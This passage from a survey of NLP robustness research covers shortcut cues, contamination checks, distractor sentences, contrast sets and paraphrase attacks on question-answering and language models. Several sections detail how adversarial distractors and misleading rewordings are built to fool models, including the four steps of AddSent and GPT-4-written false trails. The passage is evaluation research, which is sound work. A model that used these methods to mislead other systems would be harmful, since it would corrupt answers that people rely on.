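Here *s* is the score and *c* is the score expected from guessing, 33.3% with three labels. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8% when nouns were removed, so *R* = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72. For models whose scores for each label are available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first correct for a constant bias toward one label. The correction makes a large difference for some models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI items without nouns. Correcting for this raised its *R*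 from 22 to 49.

| Model | MNLI, accuracy (%) | MNLI, *R* without nouns | ANLI, accuracy (%) | ANLI, *R* without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
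| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every model that answers directly retained more on MNLI than on ANLI. MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorised it and recognised the items even without nouns. Three checks for contamination did not support this. In the first, Qwen had to restore a missing word, and it did so about as often for ANLI as for MNLI. The second measured the probability a model gave to the rarest words in each item. The third searched the published training data of an earlier OLMo model for matching sequences of 13 words. It found 72% and 71% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds but only 21% of MNLI's, so models did worse on the dataset with more of its source text in the training data. Models were also no more robust on items whose premise appeared in the training data than on other items.

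The first two checks are indirect and known to be noisy, the third finds only word-for-word copies, and the training data for most of the models are not available. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore created 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so no model could have memorised them. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, and human volunteers confirmed the 368 items. Of these, 168 imitate MNLI's style, 148 avoid its known cues, and 52 pair old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences.

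All eight language models retained more on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested retained more on the cue-free items (62% to 74%) than on the MNLI-style ones (42% to 59%). That deletion removes words like "not" and "never", which appear in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. This is good evidence that the cues, rather than memory, make MNLI-style items robust, although the cue-free hypotheses are also longer and a single volunteer labelled most of the items.

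Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before answering, is an exception on the old datasets, where it retained nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. But it answered only the first 400 items of each task, its results were not corrected for label preference, and on the new items it followed the same pattern as the others (50% against 42%). One model is too few to tell whether reasoning protects against these cues.

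Models can also answer correctly without the passage by using background knowledge, even when the question's wording contains no cue. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions with evidence passages, five models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC when they received no evidence. A simple classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the more common answer, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute most of the retained performance to biomedical knowledge.

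### What success and failure leave open

A model that can answer without the passage may still use the passage when it has one. The BioASQ models, for example, might check the evidence against what they learned in training. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that look for errors in the work of AI agents, makes the same distinction. It tests this by moving a cue while leaving the error where it is, so any change in the answer must come from the cue.

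Srikanth and Rudinger took a similar approach, rewriting the premises of SNLI examples. They also edited 300 examples from a second task, in which new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa's predictions followed the edited context about 75% of the time, although the model could score 65% on the original task from the new information alone. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's cue-free items are consistent with this result, since all eight language models labelled at least 93% of them correctly when the nouns were left in.

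A low partial-input score is equally limited as evidence that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show this with a deliberately broken dataset. They add one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the pair of codes gives the label. For example, A and B together mean entailment, A and D mean neutral, and C and B mean contradiction. Neither code word reveals the label by itself, so the codes don't help a model that sees only one sentence, but a model that sees both can use them to get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

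They found a milder version in SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the model had missed. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". Children near cameras are usually smiling in the training data, although a camera does not contradict crying.

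The wrong options in SWAG were chosen to fool a set of simple models, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT later scored 85.4% on it, close to the human score of 88.0%.

Partial-input tests miss word overlap for the same reason they miss the code words. A network needs both the question and the passage to detect that they share "open" and "traffic". SQuAD's low question-only and passage-only scores therefore don't rule out that the mechanical reader could often solve the benchmark. A test for word matching has to give the model both texts and make the match misleading.

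## Sentences that resemble the question but do not answer it

One extra sentence is enough to make the word match in the Marn passage misleading:

> The Marn bridge was designed by Anna Keller. Work began in 1931. It opened to traffic in 1936. The Orsk bridge opened to traffic in 1952.

The question is still when the Marn bridge opened to traffic, and the answer is 1936. Three sentences contain a date, so the mechanical reader counts how many of the question's content words ("Marn", "bridge", "open" and "traffic") appear in each.

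| Sentence | Shared content words |
|---|---|
| Work began in 1931. | 0 |
| It opened to traffic in 1936. | 2 (opened, traffic) |
| The Orsk bridge opened to traffic in 1952. | 3 (bridge, opened, traffic) |

The rule picks the new sentence and returns 1952 because that sentence contains the word "bridge" where the correct sentence has "it". "Orsk" shows that the new sentence is about a different bridge, but the rule counts only matching words.

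Such distractor sentences expose a weakness that Jia and Liang call overstability, in which the model cannot tell a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. The term also covers a model that keeps its answer after an edit changes the meaning of the text. The opposite fault, oversensitivity, is changing the answer when the meaning has stayed the same.

### How AddSent builds a distractor

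Jia and Liang's main procedure, AddSent, writes a distractor for a SQuAD question in four steps:

1. Alter the question. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and replaces names and numbers with words that have similar vectors. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
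2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one. The program has 26 types with one fixed fake answer each, and here it picks "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement. About 50 grammatical rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Correct the result. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

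This leaves up to five sentences. AddSent tries each one at the end of the passage and keeps the one that gives the model its worst score. If step 1 changes nothing, or no sentence remains after step 4, AddSent leaves the passage unchanged.

The alteration in step 1 keeps the test fair by leaving the right answer unchanged. A sentence about NBC, for example, can be true alongside a passage about ABC. Jia and Liang checked 100 distractors that had misled BiDAF and found only one that arguably answered the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Other versions of the test can include distractors that do answer the question. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) illustrates AddSent with the question "When was the Eiffel Tower built?" and the distractor "The tower was constructed by Gustave Eiffel in 1887", which conflicts with the passage's date of 1889.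 A model that returns 1887 has chosen the wrong one of two contradictory sentences, which is a different mistake from overstability.

Jia and Liang also tested three variants. AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, without consulting the model. AddAny ignores grammar and starts from ten random common words. It changes one word at a time, trying other common words and words from the question, and keeps the word that most reduces the model's expected F1. The result is gibberish full of question words. AddCommon works the same way but tries only common words.

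### Sixteen models and a human comparison

The tests used 1,000 questions from SQuAD 1.1's development set. Jia and Liang developed their procedures on BiDAF and another network, Match-LSTM, and then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on 12 further systems. The table gives F1 scores. The AddOneSent average is calculated from the 16 individual scores.

| | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny | AddCommon |
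|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 4.8 | 41.7 |
| BiDAF (ensemble) | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 | 2.7 | 52.6 |
| Match-LSTM | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 7.6 | 38.9 |
| Match-LSTM (ensemble) | 75.4 | 29.4 | 41.8 | 11.7 | 51.0 |
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 | – | – |
| Human | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | – | – |

Human scores also fell 13 points on AddSent, but mostly because of how it selects sentences. For each question, different groups of three crowdworkers saw up to five versions of the passage, and only the worst answer counted. People make occasional mistakes, so more versions make a failure more likely. If a group had a 7.4% chance of failing on any version, with or without a distractor, the chance of at least one failure in five would be 1 − 0.926⁵, or 32%. A trained network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same passage.

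AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison of people and models because each question has only one version. On it, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost 29 on average. When AddSent turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the four main models took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

AddAny produced the lowest scores but is weaker evidence of word matching. Its search uses one network's probabilities, so it finds strings that suit that network. Strings built against BiDAF reduced BiDAF's F1 to 4.8 but left Match-LSTM at 58.4. AddSent's sentences worked much better on other models. Those chosen against BiDAF left Match-LSTM at 32.7, close to the 27.3 for sentences chosen against Match-LSTM itself. AddCommon also lowered scores considerably without deliberately copying words from the question, so some of these failures have causes other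 than overlap.

The BiDAF ensemble's results under AddSent are better evidence. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The mechanical reader shows the same pattern. If the Marn passage had said "The Marn bridge opened to traffic in 1936", that sentence would share four content words with the question and outscore the Orsk sentence. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the ensemble's successes and 11.8% of its failures, because changing one word of a short question leaves few others for the added sentence to match. Questions that copy the passage may simply be easier, but that would not explain why nearly all the wrong answers came from the added sentence.

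### Training on distractors

An obvious remedy is to include distractors in the training data. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on SQuAD's training questions and retrained BiDAF on both the original and altered passages. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary questions hardly changed.

They then made two superficial changes to the test: they moved the distractor from the end of the passage to the start, and they used new fake answers, so that the distractor for a "who" question might name Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. On this modified test, the retrained BiDAF scored only 39.2, against 34.3 without retraining. It had apparently learned new shortcuts, ignoring the last sentence and rejecting a short list of fake answers.

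Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, argued that earlier training distractors had been too uniform. They put each distractor at a random place in the passage and drew its fake answer from all the SQuAD training answers of the right type. They tested a stronger model related to BiDAF, with distractors in 20% of its training examples.

| F1, by training data | No distractor | Distractor last | Distractor first | Random place | First, new fake answers |
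|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Training with varied distractors removed most of the weakness, wherever the distractor was placed. The distractor's position mattered more than its fake answer. A network trained with distractors only at the start scored 79.8 when the test distractor was also at the start, but 60.2 when it was at the end. Training with a fixed set of fake answers lowered the score by less than four points when the test used new ones.

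Wang and Bansal then marked for the network which words in the passage had a synonym or antonym in the question, and vice versa. This raised the AddSent score from 77.0 to 78.9 with varied training, and from 42.5 to only 44.6 without it. Of the errors that remained after both changes, a third came from the distractor, and nearly all the rest were on questions that the network also got wrong when there was no distractor.

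This is good evidence that a fairly small network can learn to check whether a matching sentence is about the right thing. Wang and Bansal argue that ordinary SQuAD training does little to teach this, because most answers are in sentences built like the question and a model that relies on this similarity is rarely wrong. It is less certain how far the new skill extends, because all the distractors in the table came from the same rules for altering a question, and the information about antonyms came from WordNet, which AddSent also uses to make its alterations.

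Pre-training alone helped only a little. *QAInfomax* (2019) reports that the smaller BERT model, trained on SQuAD without distractors, scored 51.0 on AddSent and 63.4 on AddOneSent. Its F1 on ordinary questions is about 88, so it lost about 37 and 25 points, compared with 41 and 30 for BiDAF. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) tested perturbing a model's internal representations during training, which improved its general performance but did not defend it effectively against distractors. KAR, which uses WordNet as Wang and Bansal's network does, had the smallest gap between ordinary and distractor scores.

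### Changing the question instead of adding a sentence

A tester can also create a misleading match by changing the question. The original Marn passage doesn't answer "When did the Orsk bridge open to traffic?", but it still contains "opened to traffic" beside a date. SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions work the same way, since crowdworkers wrote them to look like answerable questions about the same paragraph.

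The overall scores give a rough estimate of how often models correctly abstain. Since 48.9% of the test questions have no answer, a model that never abstains cannot exceed 51.1 F1. Even with perfect answers to every answerable question, a model would have to abstain on at least 22% of the unanswerable ones to reach the BiDAF variant's score of 62.1, 65% to reach BERT's 83.1, and 79% to reach RoBERTa's 89.8.

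Pre-trained encoders therefore reject most questions of this kind after training on similar ones. As with AddSent, the training and test questions come from the same source, so a model may have learned how SQuAD's writers usually make a question unanswerable. The skill seems less reliable than the scores suggest, because the smaller ELECTRA model treated nearly half of Bandel and colleagues' unanswerable questions with high word overlap as answerable.

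### Small edits that change the answer

A contrast set is a group of nearly identical examples with different right answers. In 2020, a group led by Gardner proposed testing models on contrast sets that experts make by editing existing test items by hand. For the Marn question, one version of the passage might say "It opened to traffic in 1936" and another "It opened to pedestrians in 1936 and to traffic in 1938". Models are scored on consistency, the share of sets in which they get every version right. If a model gets 80% of the items right in each version and its errors are unrelated, it is consistent on only 64% of pairs. A model that always returns the date nearest to "opened" fails every pair like the Marn one.

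Editing passages by hand is expensive. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, generated pairs of passages automatically from templates for football reports. In one report, Naomi Daniel "curled in" a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins scored from 23, so the answer to "Who scored the farthest goal?" is Daniel. If Daniel "almost curled in" her shot, or "was prevented from curling in" it, the answer becomes Collins, although nearly all the words are the same.

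A model trained on Wikipedia paragraphs might fail because its training data included no questions about the farthest goal. To account for this, Schlegel and colleagues created a control version that omits Daniel's sentence, so that Collins is again correct. Their measure, DICE, is the percentage of questions answered correctly in both the original and control versions that the model also answers correctly in the altered version. If a model answers 1,000 questions correctly in both the original and control versions, and 150 of those correctly in the altered version, its DICE score is 15.

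The study tested 12 models, each trained separately on SQuAD 1.1, HotpotQA, NewsQA and DROP, which involves simple arithmetic. The challenge set contained 4,200 triples of original, altered and control reports. ALBERT and T5 in the table are two further families of pre-trained models.

| Model | F1 on SQuAD | DICE, trained on SQuAD | DICE, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 12 | 11 |
| BERT (large) | 89.4 | 15 | 15 |
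| RoBERTa (large) | 93.3 | 16 | 18 |
| T5 (large) | 93.1 | 21 | 20 |
| ALBERT (xxlarge) | 94.4 | 29 | 27 |

RoBERTa matches human scores on SQuAD but was only slightly better than BiDAF at detecting that a goal had not been scored. Larger models did better, but no combination of model and training data had a DICE score above 40. Choosing at random among the names and numbers in a report gave a score of 5, while people answered correctly for 87 of 100 altered reports.

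The errors indicate overstability. In 82% of them, the model gave the answer to the unaltered report, as if the added words were not there. The model did worst on "almost" and similar adverbs, with an average DICE score of 14.

The models had seen these expressions in 5% to 22% of the training passages, depending on the dataset. But when Schlegel and colleagues checked 647 training questions with such an expression near the answer, the expression changed the answer in only one. A smaller BERT model trained on 12,000 original and 12,000 altered reports reached a DICE score of 98. Some of that success came from regularities in the templates, since models with either the question or most of the passage masked also beat guessing on some versions. Still, the result shows that the low scores are not a fixed limit of the architecture.

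### Plausible false trails for language models

Language models need no fine-tuning on a benchmark, so they have less opportunity to learn its shortcuts. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) first tried an older attack, AddDoc, on three open models. AddDoc adds paragraphs to HotpotQA that share many words with the question. It had been very effective against fine-tuned models, but it did not lower these models' scores. On 2,000 examples, Mixtral 8x7B scored an F1 of 58.0 with or without the attack, and two Llama 2 models scored about a point higher with it.

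Bhuiya and colleagues wrote distractors that imitate the whole line of reasoning needed to answer a question. One HotpotQA question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The real paragraphs name the arena and give its capacity as 3,677 seated. A program changed "home" to "playoff", and GPT-4 wrote two matching paragraphs, one placing the team's playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena and the other giving that arena's capacity as 4,500. A careful reader can reject the false paragraphs because they concern playoff games, though some readers might object that playoff games can be home games.

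| F1 on HotpotQA | Original paragraphs | With false trails |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| Longformer (fine-tuned encoder) | 82.1 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4, two fake paragraphs | 87.1 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4, four fake paragraphs | 91.1 | 77.0 |

GPT-4 answered only 250 questions, in two different groups, so its original scores differ. It was the most robust model, although it had written the distractors.

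The language models and the fine-tuned encoder also differed in what misled them. Some versions of the test included fake paragraphs that stated a final answer, such as an arena's capacity, but no fake paragraph leading to it. The language models lost less F1 on these versions than on the others (16 points instead of 24 for GPT-3.5), while Longformer, the fine-tuned encoder, lost more (24 instead of 20). Bhuiya and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuned encoders rely more on simple word matching.

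Their human comparison is weaker than Jia and Liang's. Five participants answered 49 multiple-choice questions and saw only the relevant lines, real and fake. Their average score was 70.6%, or 84.6% under a scoring method based on agreement between them. Nobody answered the questions without the fake lines, so the study cannot show that people are unaffected by them.

### Two very different results for Gemini

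Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on MuSiQue, the more strictly constructed multi-hop dataset, and reached very different estimates. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added either a random document or a distractor that a language model had written for that question. All seven models it tested reason at length before answering.

| Score on MuSiQue | No distractor | Random document | Question-like distractor |
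|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without a distractor. Its score barely fell with the random document but dropped 50 points with the question-like one. Resemblance to the question made little difference for DeepSeek-R1, whose score fell almost as much with the random document as with the question-like one.

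Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) found a much smaller effect for the same Gemini model in *CRiT-QA*. They first rewrote MuSiQue's supporting paragraphs with fictional names and facts, so that models could not answer from memory. Then they added false chains that diverge from the correct chain at different steps and end in an answer of the right type. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured the effect of each change separately for two of them.

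| Exact match | Original MuSiQue | Fictional facts | Fictional facts and false chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1 | 50.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0 | 24.8 | 19.3 |

Adding the false chains lowered Gemini's score by about three points and Qwen's by five or six, less than the rewriting did. The size of Gemini's drop is uncertain because Yun and colleagues' main results list its score on the finished dataset as 44.3 instead of 47.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 54.9 on MuSiQue to 40.3, but that drop reflects both the rewriting and the false chains.

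The gap between three points and 50 more likely comes from the distractors than from scoring, which cannot plausibly explain so large a difference. Yun and colleagues' false chains use relations that differ in meaning from those in the question, so a model that checks the relation can reject them. Lee and colleagues generated each distractor directly from the question and filtered out those that helped to solve it, but this filter differs from Jia and Liang's check that a distractor doesn't contradict the right answer. If some of Lee and colleagues' distractors do contradict it, part of Gemini's loss comes from choosing the wrong source rather than from overstability.

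### Distractors in long documents

Systems that retrieve documents for a language model unintentionally produce distractors because they rank documents by similarity to the question. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) found that the irrelevant passages a search system ranks highest are also the most likely to mislead the model, so better search may bring more harmful distractors. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that a small language model, nanochat, was less accurate when given the answer passage along with the best-matching documents that lacked the answer than when given the answer passage alone. This was true wherever the answer passage appeared in the prompt.

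Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how many passages that resemble the question but do not answer it are needed to mislead a model. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with one passage that contains the answer and many that do not. Among the passages without the answer, a proportion *p* were hard distractors, Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had returned for the question. The rest were random passages or repeated filler such as "The grass is green."

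Their explanation uses attention, which a language model distributes over all the text in the prompt. In a simplified form of their formula, the attention that remains on the answer passage, relative to a prompt with no hard distractors, is

*A*(*p*) = 1 / (1 + *p*(*r* − 1)),

where *r* is how many times more attention a hard distractor attracts than an easy one of the same length. If *r* is 55, making a tenth of the distractors hard leaves 1/(1 + 0.1 × 54), or 16%, of the original attention. Making all of them hard leaves 2%. The first tenth therefore causes most of the loss.

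Accuracy followed a similar but less extreme curve in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-Next-80B. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the first tenth of the hard distractors caused 58% of the total fall in accuracy, compared with 10% if the decline had been steady. This means that removing half the hard distractors from a long prompt does little to restore accuracy. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by shortening the prompt, unless it removed almost all the hard distractors.

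### Reasoning before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning could detect that the Orsk sentence is about another bridge. But in Bhuiya and colleagues' main tests, language models split each question into sub-questions, answered them in turn, and were still misled by the distracting text. More elaborate prompting made little difference. In one comparison, Llama 2 13B lost 19.4 points of F1 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 16.2 with self-consistency, which samples several lines of reasoning and takes the most common answer. Llama 2 70B lost about 15 and 14 points, respectively.

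Those models had no special training in reasoning. Lee and colleagues tested seven models that had such training, and most lost far more accuracy to question-like distractors than to random documents. They also report that, with distractors present, accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer, and conclude that extra reasoning gives a model more chances to misinterpret the distractor. But models may also reason longer on questions they find harder, which would produce the same pattern. Access to search and a calculator improved scores on clean prompts but lowered them when distractors were present.

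The results show that reasoning does not reliably protect models against distractors. They do not show whether it helps, because they do not compare one model's performance on the same distractors with reasoning switched on and off. The newest Claude and Gemini models in these studies date from 2025, and stronger models have since appeared.

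## Rewording the question

A distractor sentence misleads a model by sharing more words with the question than the right sentence does. A tester can also remove the words that the right sentence shares with the question, by asking the same thing differently:

> In what year could vehicles first use the Marn bridge?

The original Marn passage still gives the answer, 1936. Neither dated sentence contains any of the new question's content words, which are "year", "vehicles", "first", "use", "Marn" and "bridge".

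| Sentence | Words shared with the original question | Words shared with the new question |
|---|---|---|
| Work began in 1931. | 0 | 0 |
| It opened to traffic in 1936. | 2 (opened, traffic) | 0 |

The mechanical reader breaks ties by taking the earlier sentence, so it now answers 1931.

### Oversensitivity and paraphrase invariance

A model is paraphrase-invariant, or free of oversensitivity, if its answer never changes when a question is reworded. Formally, *f*(*p*, *q*) = *f*(*p*, *q*′) for every passage *p* and any two questions *q* and *q*′ with the same meaning. A paraphrase-invariant model can still be inaccurate. For example, it could give the same wrong answer, 1931, to every version of the Marn question.

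Because the mechanical reader follows words, it is both oversensitive and overstable. It is oversensitive because rewording a question can change its answer even when the meaning stays the same, and overstable because its answer can stay the same when a small edit changes the meaning. Asked when the Orsk bridge opened to traffic, it would still answer 1936, because "open" and "traffic" match. Asking when vehicles could first use the bridge removes those matches without changing the meaning.

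Passing a rewording test is weaker evidence than failing one. If the mechanical reader chose the later sentence in a tie, it would answer 1936 to both versions of the question, even though it would have matched no words in the second.

### Rewriting rules for BiDAF

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for small rewordings that make a model fail on many questions. Their procedure uses only the model's answers and has four steps:

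1. Translate each question into other languages and back to produce paraphrases.
2. Score how well each paraphrase keeps the meaning, using *S* = min(1, *P*(*x*′|*x*) / *P*(*x*|*x*)). Here *P*(*x*′|*x*) is the probability that the round trip turns question *x* into paraphrase *x*′, and *P*(*x*|*x*) is the probability that it returns *x* unchanged. If these are 0.01 and 0.02, *S* is 0.5.
3. Where a paraphrase with a high enough score turns a right answer into a wrong one, convert the edit into a search-and-replace rule.
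4. Discard rules that often change the meaning according to the score, then choose a small set that spoils as many answers as possible.

The table shows rules they found for BiDAF on SQuAD, with the share of its correct answers that each rule turned into wrong ones.

| Rule | Example | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| "?" becomes "??" | How long is the Rhine?? | 3% |
| "What" and a present-tense verb become "What's" | What's a Hauptlied? | 2% |
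| "So" goes before "what" and a verb | So what is a new trend in teaching? | 2% |
| "And" goes before "what" and a past-tense verb | And what did Tesla develop in 1887? | 2% |
| "What is" or "who is" becomes "what's" or "who's" | What's the oncorhynchus also called? | 1% |
| "What" before a noun becomes "which" | Which health problem did Tesla have in 1879? | 1% |

BiDAF correctly gave the length of the Rhine as "1,230 km", but when the question ended with a second question mark, it answered "more than 1,050,000". The mechanical reader would not make this mistake, because it ignores punctuation and words such as "so" and "what". BiDAF therefore depends on wording in a way that the mechanical reader does not, perhaps because some forms are rare in its training questions.

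Two details make the effect look larger than it is. Ribeiro and colleagues counted only right answers that became wrong, so any wrong answers that became right would make the net loss smaller. Some of the new answers are also partly right. When "What has been the result of this publicity?" became "What's been the result of this publicity?", the answer changed from "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct" to "teacher misconduct", which still has an F1 of 0.57.

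The score for meaning is also unreliable. People who reviewed rules for two other tasks accepted an average of 17.3 out of 20 for film reviews but only 8.7 out of 20 for questions about images. No one reviewed the SQuAD rules in this way. As printed, the second rule in the table would turn "What causes precipitation to fall?" into "What's precipitation to fall?", and a wrong answer to that garbled question would not show that a model is oversensitive.

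### Close paraphrases and misleading ones

Rewording a question can remove a helpful word match with the passage or create a misleading one. In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) built a test set for each case from SQuAD 1.1's development questions.

For the first set, a neural network rewrote questions using words and phrases from a database of paraphrases. Two crowdworkers rated each of 3,000 results, and Gan and Ng kept only those that both considered equivalent to the original. Keeping one paraphrase per question left 1,062. They chose the paraphrases without reference to the tested models, so the set does not favour paraphrases that cause failures. In one example, changing "associated with" to "related to" in a question about a law of thermodynamics changed a model's answer from "Second law of thermodynamics" to "nonconservative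 forces".

For the second set, they rewrote 56 questions by hand, using words from the passage that appear near a wrong answer of the right type. One passage says that *Doctor Who* instalments "have been televised since 1963" and that filming for HDTV started with a 2009 special. The question "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" became "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", and the predicted answer changed from 2009 to 1963.

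The table gives F1 for the original questions, for their paraphrases, and for the same paraphrases after retraining.

| Model | Close set: original | Paraphrased | After retraining | Misleading set: original | Paraphrased | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 63.2 | 73.9 |
| DrQA | 76.3 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 73.5 | 75.9 | 81.6 | 38.3 | 47.5 |

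Close paraphrases lowered F1 by two to three points. BERT lost about as much as BiDAF, although BERT scored much higher on the original questions. The misleading paraphrases lowered F1 by 26 to 43 points. These errors are a form of oversensitivity, but like the errors on AddSent, they are caused by a sentence that matches the question without answering it.

When the 56 questions were reworded, BERT's exact-match correct answers fell from 46 to 32, and BiDAF's from 42 to 17. Chance alone is unlikely to produce falls this large, but their exact sizes are uncertain because the set is very small. Gan and Ng report no independent ratings of whether the reworded questions kept their original meaning. They chose passages that contained a suitable wrong candidate, so the results do not measure how often ordinary rewordings would cause such errors.

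The models were retrained with 25,000 automatically reworded questions added to the training data. These were general paraphrases for the first test and, for the second, paraphrases that used words from near a wrong candidate answer. BERT and BiDAF gained nine to eleven points on the misleading set, but DrQA gained only one, or a single extra correct answer under exact match. No model lost more than 1.3 points on the ordinary development questions.

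### One extra word

Sen and Saffari made an even smaller change by inserting "really", "definitely" or "actually" before the main verb of each question, so that "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who really was the Norse leader". They again used a separate BERT model for each of their five datasets. One of these, QuAC, contains questions that one crowdworker asked another about a Wikipedia article.

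| F1 | Original question | With a filler word | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 69.5 | 6.1 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 67.6 | 5.9 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 54.8 | 5.3 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 56.5 | 2.2 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 31.2 | 2.1 |

Their text reports drops of 2 to 5 points, but the scores in their table show drops of 2.1 to 6.1, with three of the five above 5. Since the models can abstain, some of these drops may come from abstaining rather than choosing a different answer. The added words can also carry meaning. For example, "Who really invented the telescope?" suggests that the usual answer is wrong.

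In a second test, Sen and Saffari negated the questions, for example by changing "was" to "wasn't", and measured how often the models still gave the original answer. A good model should change its answer here. The Natural Questions model's F1 against the original answers fell by only 4.6 points, less than the 5.9 points it lost when they added a filler word, so it was overstable to negation and oversensitive to filler.

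The SQuAD 2.0 model seemed to handle negation much better, giving the original answer less than 3% of the time. But 85% of the SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" are unanswerable, as are 89% of those containing "never". The model could have learned to abstain when it sees these words.

### Paraphrased benchmarks for language models

Language models learn from far more varied text than SQuAD's questions, so they might cope better with rewording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA, RACE and SciQ. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions and kept the answer options the same.

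On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models scored lower on the reworded questions. On MMLU, 28 did worse, five showed no clear change and one did better. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark (1 means an identical order).

The count of 28 does not show how much worse the models did. Lunardi and colleagues simulated 1,000 scores per model by picking one version of every question at random, then checked whether the original score was higher than three quarters of them. Each simulated score averages thousands of questions, so the scores lie close together, and a loss of less than a point can count as a fall.

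A model can also be almost perfectly consistent across paraphrases only because it ignores the question. Six of the 34 models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all close to 25%, which suggests that they nearly always chose the same option number whatever the question was. Such models may help to explain why, among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent. Among larger models, the more accurate ones were more consistent.

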